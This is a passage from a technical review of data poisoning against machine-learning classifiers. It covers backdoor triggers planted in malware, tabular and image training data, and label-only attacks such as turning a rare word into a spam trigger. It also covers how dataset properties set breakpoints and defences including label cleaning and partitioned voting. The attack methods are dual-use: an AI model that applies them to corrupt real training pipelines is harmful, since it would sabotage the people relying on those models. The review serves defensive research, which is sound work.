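Poisoning 6,000 of 600,000 training files (1%) this way let through over 97% of the marked malware that a clean LightGBM model had caught. That attacker could set features freely. When the researchers restricted the trigger to 17 features that a tool could change in a working Windows program, 1% poison let through about 44%. Doubling the poison recovered most of the loss caused by the restriction. Under the same restriction, an attacker with only a fifth of the training data and no access to the model got about 11% through with 1% poison and 40% with 4%.

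Triggers also work on tabular data. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) used a neural network to compute a set of small changes to a record's features, then used the same changes as a trigger against XGBoost. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time on all five datasets, which covered subjects such as bank marketing and forest cover. A simpler trigger, made of random values within the normal range of a few features, worked on at least 99.7% of inputs when 2% of the data was poisoned.

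Pleiter and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, changed one feature to a value outside its normal range. This attack usually had a near-perfect success rate against XGBoost at very low poisoning rates, but on HIGGS, a particle physics dataset, it needed a poisoning rate of 1% to reach 96% success.

| Learner | Study and data | Record share | Trigger success |
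|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Peinemann and colleagues, spam | 0.05% (one record) | 100% |
| LightGBM | Severi and colleagues, Windows programs | 0.25% | over 50% |
| LightGBM | Severi and colleagues, Windows programs | 1% | over 97% |
| XGBoost | Tajalli and colleagues, five tables | 1% | 94% to 100% |
| XGBoost | Pleiter and colleagues, HIGGS | 1% | 96% |
| Random forest | Severi and colleagues, PDF files | 1.5% | 79% |
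| Linear SVM | Severi and colleagues, Android apps | 2% | 57% |

The results for the two linear SVMs depend heavily on the trigger. The spam attacker could choose any feature values. The Android attacker could only add entries to an app's lists of permissions and hardware, had to leave the labels correct, and worked out the trigger on a different model.

A trigger made of common values can also fail. Tajalli and colleagues tested one on census records, using an approach from Pleiter and colleagues that keeps each value within its feature's normal range. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked on only 19% of inputs against XGBoost. Many honest records may contain parts of such a trigger, and their labels weaken the association the attacker wants the model to learn.

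### Triggers planted with labels alone

Contributors who only label records can't stamp a corner square on the training images, which rules out that attack on the shallow learners. If a pixel is black in every training image, no set of labels can give it a weight in a regularised linear model, because each record affects a weight in proportion to the feature's value, which is zero here. A decision tree can't split on a pixel that never varies. For nearest neighbours, stamping the square on a test image increases its squared distance to every stored image by the same amount, so its neighbours stay the same.

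The situation is different when the trigger resembles something in the honest records. *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, by Jha, Hayase and Oh, describes an attack for crowd workers who collude on labels. The attacker first trains a network on stamped images and records how its weights change. The attacker then searches for labels on the *unstamped* images that push the weights through similar changes, and flips the labels for which the search most strongly favors a wrong class.

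With 2% of the labels flipped in CIFAR-10, a faint wave pattern across the whole image worked as a trigger 99.4% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 percentage points. A trigger of three altered pixels worked only 30% of the time, even with 3% of the labels flipped, which fits the idea that the attack needs clean images that already contain something like the trigger.

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) reproduced the wave result, with 99.7% success at 3% flipped labels. Their corner-patch trigger reached only 32.4%, compared with 99.9% in the original study. This may be because their patch changed nine pixels, while the original study put a 3 × 3 patch in all four corners.

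Both studies attacked deep networks, so their percentages don't apply to shallow classifiers. The attackers also choose which images to mislabel, which contributors can seldom do when a platform assigns their work.

An attacker who can change only labels could use a rare word as the trigger against a shallow text classifier. If the word appears in 0.4% of emails, nearly all of them spam, relabelling half of those emails as legitimate corrupts 0.2% of the dataset and removes most of the word's value as evidence of spam. Relabelling them all makes the word evidence that an email is legitimate. The attacker can then add the word to new spam, though one word may not outweigh the rest of the message.

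## How the dataset changes the breakpoint

The same attacks on the same learner can do more than ten times as much damage on one dataset as on another. At an added ratio of 3% (a record share of 2.9%), the best known attacks raise a linear SVM's error by 2.4 percentage points on MNIST images of 1s and 7s, and by 31.9 points on the Enron emails. Under these attacks, the SVM's breakpoint is below 2.9% on Enron. On the digits, even a record share of 9.1% does not cause material loss.

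### Separation, spread and range

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* links the difference to three properties of the data. A linear classifier gives each record a score, the weighted sum of its features, and the study measures all three properties on the scores from the clean classifier:

- Separation is the distance between the two classes' average scores.
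- Spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, pooled over both classes.
- Range is the distance between the highest and lowest scores that any permitted record could get.

Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies the separation, spread and range by ten without changing any prediction, so the study compares the ratios of separation to spread and separation to range. Datasets with higher ratios should be safer.

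The first ratio determines how much a shift in the boundary raises the error. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the boundary lies halfway between the averages. If the averages are six standard deviations apart, moving the boundary by one standard deviation raises the error from 0.1% to 1.1%. If they are two standard deviations apart, the same move raises it from 16% to 26%.

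The range matters because it limits how badly a poisoned record can fit. An SVM's penalty on a misclassified record is at least 1, so its error rate can't exceed its average penalty. Training picks the weights with the lowest total penalty, which is no higher than the total under the clean weights. Under those weights, a poisoned record's penalty is at most 1 plus the range, provided the boundary lies within the range. For an added ratio r, this gives

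error after the attack ≤ average clean penalty + r × (1 + range)

With a clean penalty of 0.05 (including the small term that discourages large weights) and an added ratio of 3%, increasing the range from 4 to 20 raises the limit on the error from 20% to 68%, which offers no protection.

The study ran four attacks on undefended linear models and kept the most damaging result for each dataset. The table gives error increases in percentage points at an added ratio of 3%, along with the ratios for the SVM.

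| Dataset | Clean SVM error | Increase, SVM | Increase, logistic regression | Separation / spread | Separation / range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 6.8 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
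| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 33.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

(Elsewhere the study lists Dogfish's increase as 8.7 points, which appears to be its total error after the attack.)

A dataset's clean error does not reliably predict how easily an attacker can damage the classifier. The researchers filtered Enron by removing the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary. This almost eliminated the clean error, but the dataset was as fragile as before. Adult has by far the highest clean error and is among the hardest datasets to damage further.

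Adult fits the pattern partly because of how the researchers calculated its ratios. They used only the test records that the clean classifier got right, reasoning that an attack can add errors only among those. On all the test records, Adult's ratio of separation to spread is 1.45, which is close to Enron's and would wrongly suggest a fragile dataset. The ratio of separation to range is less misleading, at 0.18. The comparison also covers only seven datasets, including three pairs of digits and two versions of Enron.

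Experiments that changed one dataset at a time give better evidence of cause. In one, researchers kept the honest images of 1s and 7s unchanged but allowed poisoned pixels to be brighter than white. The SVM's error rose by 2.4 percentage points under the normal maximum pixel value, 3.6 when the maximum was doubled, 9.8 at seven times the normal value and 15.6 at ten times. The attacker's share of the records stayed at 2.9% throughout, so a looser limit on feature values was enough to turn a minor loss into a material one.

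In another experiment, the researchers replaced up to 30% of the images, those farthest from the boundary, with copies of the images closest to it. Clean error barely changed, but the damage from the attack rose from 2.4 points to 8.1. The replacement also halved the ratio of separation to range, to 0.12. Doubling the brightness limit had produced the same ratio but only 3.6 points of damage, so most of the extra damage probably came from crowding images near the boundary.

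The collector can change these ratios without changing the records by choosing different features. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from neural networks of varying quality. Features from better networks had higher values for both ratios, and the damage was smaller. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the increase in error. When the researchers excluded trucks and ships from the networks' training data, the correlation weakened to −0.66 for separation to spread and −0.90 for separation to range.

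These results don't prove that any of the datasets is safe. The researchers' approximate upper limit on the error from any attack at an added ratio of 3% was 20.1% for the 1s and 7s and 34.9% for Dogfish. The best known attacks reach 3.6% and 8.7%, so a stronger attack could still cause material loss on either dataset.

### Does a hard dataset break sooner?

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, compared chosen label flips on ten datasets of differing difficulty. Their attack, Falfa, has the same objective as ALFA, the label-flipping attack on SVMs, and also alternates between choosing flips and retraining. With the logistic loss, each label contributes separately to the objective, which speeds up the search. On the slowest dataset, Falfa took 22 seconds and ALFA took 406.

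Falfa attacked a neural network with two hidden layers, so its results don't give breakpoints for shallow classifiers. ALFA attacked an RBF SVM. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when 10% of labels are flipped. Clean accuracy is the average over the classifiers in the study.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ALFA, RBF SVM | Falfa, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 100.0% | 10.9 | 10.3 |
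| Texture | 99.8% | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Ringnorm | 97.8% | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Breastcancer | 95.0% | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| HTRU2 | 92.6% | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Phoneme | 85.6% | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| Australian | 81.9% | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| CMC | 77.5% | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Abalone | 76.5% | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| Yeast | 65.8% | 10.4 | 2.3 |

A dataset's difficulty doesn't predict how much accuracy the classifier loses. The correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy lost is −0.07 for the SVM, which lost about as much on the easiest dataset as on the hardest. For the network, the correlation is 0.45, but it falls to about 0.03 without Yeast. Many of the differences in loss are small compared with the variation between the five repetitions, which was typically two to five points.

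The same loss of accuracy can leave one classifier far better than guessing and another only slightly better. On Banknote, always guessing the larger class would score about 56%, and an SVM that has lost 11 points is still far above that. On Yeast, guessing would score about 52%, and a loss of 10 points removes about three quarters of the classifier's advantage over guessing. On CMC, 77% of the training records belong to one class, and even the clean classifiers hardly beat guessing.

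The curve is also flatter for a hard dataset because the model has less accuracy to lose. On Yeast, Chang and colleagues found that flipping more labels had little further effect on test accuracy but raised accuracy on the poisoned training labels. They suggest that once a model is near chance on test data, the attack can progress only by choosing labels that are easier to fit. Random flips, by contrast, lowered both accuracies. A collector who judges the data by how well a model fits its training labels could therefore mistake a heavily poisoned dataset for an easy one.

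### More data raises the number, not always the share

If the breakpoint stays at 2% of the records as a dataset grows, an attacker has to supply 200 records in a dataset of 10,000 and 2,000 in a dataset of 100,000. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that the percentage an attacker must control depends on how much clean data the task requires.

Their conjecture concerns one input at a time. Let n be the smallest number of clean records from which some learner can predict that input's label with a fixed reliability. If the dataset has N records, an attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed and can insert and remove records should be able to reduce any learner to guessing that label by changing on the order of N/n records.

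If N is 10,000 and n is 50, the attacker must control about 200 records, or 2%. A random sample of 50 would then contain one poisoned record on average, which gives some intuition for the rule. With 100,000 records, the attacker would need 2,000, which is still 2%. Better features that cut n to 25 would double both the number and the share. The rule holds only up to an unknown constant, so the true figure for 10,000 records could be 50 or 800.

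Wang and colleagues proved this kind of scaling for three idealised tasks:

- The records fall into k obvious groups, and the learner only has to find out which label goes with which group. This takes on the order of k clean records, and poisoning on the order of 1/k of the dataset defeats any learner.
- The inputs are m unrelated items whose labels the learner has to memorise. The same result holds with m in place of k.
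- Each class is a round, bell-shaped cloud. When an input lies almost as close to another class's centre as to its own, the learner needs more clean records and tolerates less poison.

For other tasks the rule remains a conjecture, and it seems to fail where honest labels are noisy. Suppose a single input has 10,000 labels, of which 55% are right. A majority vote needs about 270 clean labels to be right 95% of the time, so N/n is 37, but an attacker would have to flip about 500 labels to tie the vote. If 51% of the labels are right, N/n falls to 1.5, but the attacker still needs about 100 flips. The number of flips needed is about 14 times N/n in the first case and nearly 70 times in the second, so no fixed constant can account for the difference.

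The conjecture can also overstate the risk to overall accuracy. Records that flip one prediction may not affect another, so an attacker may need more records to break every prediction than to break one. The number n also doesn't reflect the range of values that features are allowed to take. Letting poisoned pixels be brighter than white greatly increased the damage to the SVM without changing how many clean images a learner needs.

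The breakpoint can also vary widely between inputs in the same dataset. For about 5% of the test records in a census dataset, Gupta and colleagues proved that an attacker restricted to linear classifiers that fit every label would have to change more than 500 of the 80,136 training labels. For most of the other records, they could not prove that the attacker would have to change even one label.

Other proofs support the idea that poisoning a fixed share of the records stays dangerous however large the dataset is. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the training data and the target input, then alters a share η of the records. Its results use the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with 16 features and a constant term, d is 17.

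If some rule in the class is perfect, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη, according to a 2022 result. If no rule is perfect, Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the error beyond the best rule's is proportional to √(dη), apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 17 and 0.1% of records altered, dη is 1.7% and √(dη) is 13%. The constants are again unspecified, but neither quantity shrinks as the dataset grows. A learner must also make some random choices to reach the second limit, because an attacker who poisons a small share of the data can push the error of any non-random learner close to 100%.

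If the *number* of poisoned records is fixed, their share falls towards zero as the dataset grows, and a suitable learner can then tolerate them. An ordinary linear SVM may not, because Peinemann and colleagues devised a single-record trigger that is guaranteed to work on a dataset of any size if the collector sets no limit on feature values.

Small datasets can be far more fragile than the conjecture's constant share implies. Dogfish has more features per photograph than training photographs. Adding poison equal to 0.2% of the training set, or about four images to 1,800, raised the SVM's test error from 0.8% to 12.8%. Error on the clean training images rose only to 1.2%. The attacker could see the test images, and the researchers concluded that the poison had overfitted to them. The breakpoint for that test set is therefore below 0.2%, but error on new photographs of dogs and fish would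 probably rise much less.

### Honest mistakes use up part of the tolerance

Crowdsourced labels contain errors even without an attacker, and these count towards the wrong answer in training, as they do in a majority vote. The table uses the earlier example of a nearest-neighbour classifier with five neighbours, in a region where every true label is the same. It shows the share of records an attacker must mislabel at random to add ten percentage points of error, compared first with the same crowd without the attacker and then with perfect labels.

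| Honest labels wrong | Error before the attack | Attacker's share, compared with the honest crowd | Attacker's share, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 9.7% | None needed |

When a fifth of the honest contributors' labels are wrong, the attacker needs about half as many records to break the classifier as when those labels are all correct. An honest error rate of 10% lowers this classifier's accuracy by less than a percentage point, so a collector might not notice it, but it lowers the breakpoint by seven points. Collecting several labels per record can reverse some of this drop by correcting honest mistakes before training.

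Real contributors tend to mislabel the same confusing records, but the calculation spreads honest mistakes evenly over the whole dataset. Suppose a tenth of the records are of a kind that honest contributors mislabel 45% of the time. An attacker who mislabels 9.1% of those records, or 0.9% of the whole dataset, leaves their labels evenly split between right and wrong.

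## How filtering and partitioned training move the breakpoint

A collector can raise the breakpoint by repairing suspicious labels before training, or by partitioning training so that each corrupted record affects only a small part of the model. In one experiment, label repair kept a linear classifier's error close to what it was with clean training data, even though an attacker had flipped 20% of the labels. Partitioned training has proven guarantees, but they usually cover only attacks on around 1% of the records or fewer.

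### Relabelling records that disagree with their neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, the source of the greedy label-flipping attack described earlier, also proposes a defence. For each training record, the defence finds the k nearest other records and assigns their most common label if that label's share reaches a threshold η. The most harmful flips tend to lie far from the decision boundary, among correctly labelled records, so the defence can usually correct them.

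Paudice and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier with the SVM penalty, trained on 100 records at a time. They set η to 0.5 and chose k using another 100 records that the attacker couldn't alter. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half of the neighbours, so at this setting every record takes its neighbours' majority label, whatever its original label.

| Dataset | Error with 20% of labels flipped, no cleaning | Same attack, with cleaning | Clean error that makes the undefended rise ten points |
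|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.8 times the clean error | About the clean error | 5.6% |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 6.0 times | Very slightly higher | 2.0% |
| Spambase | 4.5 times | About the clean error | 2.9% |

The paper plots the error rates but doesn't list them, so the last column gives the clean error at which the undefended classifier would just reach material loss. Biggio and colleagues' SVMs had clean errors of 2–5% on pairs of digits with the same amount of training data. So the undefended breakpoint on the digits was probably at or below 20%, and cleaning raised it above 20% for this attack.

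On clean data, the defence slightly increased the error because it also relabels unpoisoned records where the classes overlap. A larger k worked better against heavy poisoning, and a smaller k worked better when there was little or none. Raising η left more labels unchanged, which reduced both the added error on clean data and the protection against poisoning.

The attacker chose flips to damage the plain classifier, without allowing for the cleaning. A better plan is to concentrate the flips, much as Koh and colleagues clustered their poisoned records, because cleaning is a local majority vote and fails once wrong labels outnumber right ones nearby. In a region where every true label is the same, cleaning with k = 11 reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to 1.2%, or from 40% to 25%, but raises it from 60% to 75%. If the region holds a tenth of the data, an attacker could reach 60% there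 by flipping 6% of all labels.

Crowdsourced records can cluster without any planning. If a dishonest volunteer walks but reports "standing", the nearest neighbours of each wrong record may be the same person's other wrong records. A collector who knows who submitted each record could exclude a contributor's own records when choosing neighbours, but several colluding contributors with similar records would still evade the filter.

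### Cleaning combined with altered training records

Paracha (2025), in *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, proposed a defence called SecureLearn. It cleans the data and then also trains on deliberately altered records, which should make the model less sensitive to small changes in the features. The tests covered random wrong labels, poisoning aimed at a subgroup, and Paracha's own attack, which exploits outliers.

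With 20% of the data poisoned by the outlier attack, random forests defended by SecureLearn kept a recall (the share of true members of a class that the model finds) of at least 84.2% and an F1 of at least 81.5%. The defended decision trees kept a recall of at least 78.2%. The thesis gives their lowest F1 as 7.80%, which is almost certainly a misprint, because at that recall it would require a precision of about 4%. Gaussian naive Bayes did worst, with a recall as low as 57% and an F1 of 56% on MNIST, which contradicts the thesis's claim that recall and F1 stayed above 75% for every model. The average loss of accuracy was 3%. These figures cover only the defended models, so they don't show how far SecureLearn moved the breakpoint.

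### One record, one vote

Partitioned training doesn't try to find the poison. Levine and Feizi's version, in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, works as follows:

1. Assign each record to one of k parts by a fixed rule that uses its features but ignores its label. For images, the rule can be to add up the pixel values, divide by k and take the remainder.
2. Train a separate model on each part. Fix the random settings, so that the same part always produces the same model.
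3. To classify an input, give each model one vote.

Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote 70 to 30 for "spam". Changing one training label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote, and each changed vote narrows the lead by two. After 19 changes the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and "spam" still wins. A twentieth change could produce a tie, which the method settles in favour of whichever class comes first in its list.

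If the rule in step 1 used the label, flipping a label could move a record to another part and affect two votes. An attacker who can change features can move records even when the rule ignores labels, so a replaced record counts as two changes.

The proof makes no assumptions about the learner or the attacker's skill. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers trigger attacks, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. The vote on an image with the trigger still has a margin, and each poisoned record can still change only one vote. Peinemann and colleagues' single-record trigger would compromise one model out of 100.

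Anything the models share can break the guarantee. Levine and Feizi found that the neural network code they were adapting scaled each image using statistics from the whole training set. They corrected this because it would have let one record influence every part. A collector who also cleans labels has to do so separately within each part, because otherwise one flipped label could change its neighbours' labels in several parts.

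### What the vote guarantees on real data

The guarantee can never exceed half the number of models, so splitting the data into more parts raises this limit, but models trained on smaller parts perform worse. The table shows this trade-off on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German road signs. The last two columns give the largest attack for which at least half of all test images were classified correctly and guaranteed to stay that way.

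| Dataset | What the attacker can do | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Flip labels | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 | 0.8% |
| MNIST | Flip labels | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 | 1.1% |
| MNIST | Insert or remove records | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 0.05% |
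| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Insert or remove records | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 0.02% |
| Road signs | Flip labels | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 | 0.4% |

On MNIST, 3,000 models that were right only 58% of the time reached 94% accuracy by voting, because their mistakes were spread over the nine wrong digits.

The label-flipping results for CIFAR-10 and the road signs are the most relevant to shallow classifiers. If the attacker can change only the labels, the collector can safely use all the images, without labels, to train a network that turns each image into features. The collector then needs to train only a linear classifier on those features for each part. If the attacker can insert images, the collector can't do this and has to train a whole network on the few records in each part, which is why the guarantee for CIFAR-10 drops to nine changes.

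The proofs rule out a ten-point loss only for attacks smaller than these shares, because accuracy of 50% is already far more than ten points below the clean figure. The shares are therefore not breakpoints for material loss. However, the proofs let the attacker choose a different set of records for each test image. A real attacker has to choose one set for all of them and would probably do less damage.

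If Wang and colleagues' lethal dose conjecture is right, no defence can do much better than partitioned training. If each part needs n clean records to train a useful classifier, a dataset of N records can be split into about N/n parts. Overturning the classifiers' vote then takes on the order of N/n changes, which matches the conjectured limit.

### Splitting by contributor

A guarantee against 19 changed records offers little protection if one contributor can submit thousands. Suppose five malicious contributors submit 50 records each, and the collector assigns these records at random to 100 parts. On average, the records land in about 92 of the parts, enough to overturn any vote.

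The collector can instead assign whole contributors to parts, using a fixed rule based on the account's identity. The theorem in *Deep Partition Aggregation* is about records, but the same counting applies to contributors, because all of one person's records are in one part and can change at most one vote. A 70 to 30 result therefore survives 19 malicious contributors, however many records each submits and whatever the records contain. The result for a pooled dataset is derived here from that theorem, but *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved the equivalent for federated learning. It groups clients by a hash of the user ID, which a client can't change after registering. *CARVY-FL* (2026) uses the same counting for groups that don't overlap.

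In one of Cao and colleagues' tests, 1,000 clients shared the MNIST images equally and formed 500 groups, so each group had about 120 images. With 100 malicious clients (10%), at least 81% of the test images were guaranteed to get the right label. For each of these, the correct digit must have led by about 200 of the 500 votes. Cao and colleagues also proved that no larger guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the models learn.

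The share of malicious contributors that a vote can withstand depends on how many people are in each part. Nineteen malicious contributors are 1.9% of the total when 1,000 people are split into 100 parts, but 19% when 100 people each have their own part. With k parts and n contributors, the guaranteed share can't exceed k/(2n), which is 25% in the federated test.

With Shahid and colleagues' phone data, a separate model could be trained for each of about 22 training volunteers. If those models voted 18 to 4 for "walking", six dishonest volunteers (27%) could not change the result. A single dishonest volunteer might break an undefended decision tree trained on the same data. But nobody has shown that a model trained on one person's movements recognises other people's well enough to produce such margins.

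Heavy contributors lose most of their influence. PhishTank's largest account, with 47% of the records, would control one vote in 100. Unlike a submission cap, this method keeps every record, but honest heavy contributors lose influence too, and the remaining 53% of the data has to be split among the other 99 models.

The guarantee counts each Sybil account as a separate malicious contributor, so one person with 20 accounts can exceed a guarantee of 19. Splitting the data by contributor removes the advantage of submitting more records per account, but the collector still has to make accounts hard to open.

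When several people label the same record, the collector has to divide the contributors into groups before merging their labels, then merge separately within each group. If the collector first estimated reliability across the whole crowd, one contributor could influence every group. Dividing the crowd leaves each group with fewer labels per record, which makes the merged labels less accurate.

### Ensembles beyond their guarantee

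An ensemble may still help against attacks too large for its guarantee. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (*Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, 2025) tested this with ensembles of 3 to 33 shallow models on balanced versions of Spambase and Musk2. The attacker flipped 2% to 11% of the labels, all from the positive class (spam or musk molecules), choosing records near the decision boundary or near the centre of the other class. On Spambase's 2,719 training records, that is 54 to 299 flips, while a vote among 33 models can be guaranteed to withstand at most 16.

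Without a defence, average recall over both datasets fell from about 0.93 on clean data to 0.88 with 2% of labels flipped and 0.70 with 11% flipped. Splitting the records by a hash, a fixed scrambling rule like the one in partitioned training, raised recall on Spambase by only 0.014 on average. The small gain is unsurprising because the hash spreads the wrong labels evenly, so each part has about the same share of them as the whole dataset.

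Bena and colleagues instead scored each record for signs of poisoning and sent the riskiest ones to a single model, which the others could outvote. This raised recall by 0.020 on average and by 0.047 when 6% or more of the labels were flipped. Without this defense, recall fell by about 0.02 for each extra percentage point of flipped labels, so the larger gain means an attacker would need to control roughly two percentage points more of the records to do the same damage. The scoring thresholds differed between the two attacks, so a collector who doesn't know which attack to expect might gain less.

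The researchers also tested how well the idea could work if the defender knew exactly which records were poisoned. The table gives average recall over all attack sizes.

| Training method | Spambase | Musk2 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, poison left in | 0.804 | 0.793 |
| Ensemble, all poison sent to one model | 0.845 | 0.722 |
| One model, poison removed | 0.874 | 0.841 |

The ensemble performed worse than no defence on Musk2, even with perfect knowledge. That dataset has only 1,525 training records, too few to divide, and the attacks hit particular clusters of molecules. Isolating the poison therefore left the other models with few examples from those clusters.

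### How far a guarantee can be from the true breakpoint

A guarantee that no attack up to a given size can succeed sets a lower bound on the breakpoint. A successful attack sets an upper bound, equal to the share of the data it used. A failed attack sets no bound, since a different one might work. The label-cleaning experiment therefore shows that the greedy attack fails at 20%, but not that the cleaned classifier is safe at that level. The breakpoint is only certain to lie between the two bounds if both are for the same learner, dataset and kind of attack.

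The voting guarantee is often far too low because it is calculated as if one flipped label were enough to change any model's vote, and many models need more. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many flips each model can withstand before its vote changes and combined the results into a guarantee for the whole vote.

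Their method works with kernel models, which classify an input by its similarity to the training records. One is an SVM with such a light penalty for errors that every training record has equal weight. Its score for an input is then a sum over the training records, in which each adds or subtracts its similarity according to its label. The cheapest attack is to flip the largest contributions in favour of the current prediction until they add up to more than half of the total. If the contributions are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −3, the total is 12. Flipping the 5 leaves a score of 2, and flipping the 4 as well makes it −6, so the prediction survives one flip but not two. For a single model, this gives the exact number for each test input, so the lower and upper bounds meet. (The kernels imitate very wide neural networks, and for a real network the result is only approximate.)

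On CIFAR-10, the researchers split the training images among ten models based on kernel regression, a related method. Vote counting alone could guarantee that a prediction would withstand at most five flips out of 50,000 labels. The new calculation showed that half of the correctly classified test images could withstand 219 flips (0.4%), more than 40 times as many. The researchers also constructed sets of flips that do change the vote, which gave an upper bound almost equal to the new guarantee.

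Using more parts lowered the figure here, from 219 flips to 173 with 1,000 parts. On MNIST it fell from 356 with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200. A single SVM trained on all of CIFAR-10 kept its correct prediction for some images after 1,000 flips, 2% of the labels, whereas a vote among 1,000 models can't guarantee more than 500. The kernel regressions in these comparisons were strongly regularised, so each already averaged over many records, and training on fewer records took away some of that protection. With very weak regularisation, adding parts did improve the guarantee at first, so partitioning seems to help most when one wrong label can easily sway the learner.

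The highest guarantee comes from the MNIST images of 1s and 7s. Levine and Feizi first grouped the 13,007 training images into two clusters without labels. They then put each image in its own partition, so the vote only had to decide which cluster was the 1s. The classifier was 95.5% accurate and stayed that accurate under any attack that flipped up to 5,952 labels (45.8%). An earlier method by Rosenfeld and colleagues had a guaranteed accuracy below 70% on the same images with 15.4% of labels flipped.

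The lower and upper bounds are equal here too. The reported figure implies that 12,456 of the labels agreed with the correct pairing and 551 didn't. After 5,952 flips, the correct pairing would still have the majority, 6,504 to 6,503. One more flip would reverse the majority, and accuracy would fall to 4.5%.

Few datasets separate into their classes so cleanly without labels. The proof also assumes that contributors only label images the collector already has, because an attacker who could add images might move the clusters.
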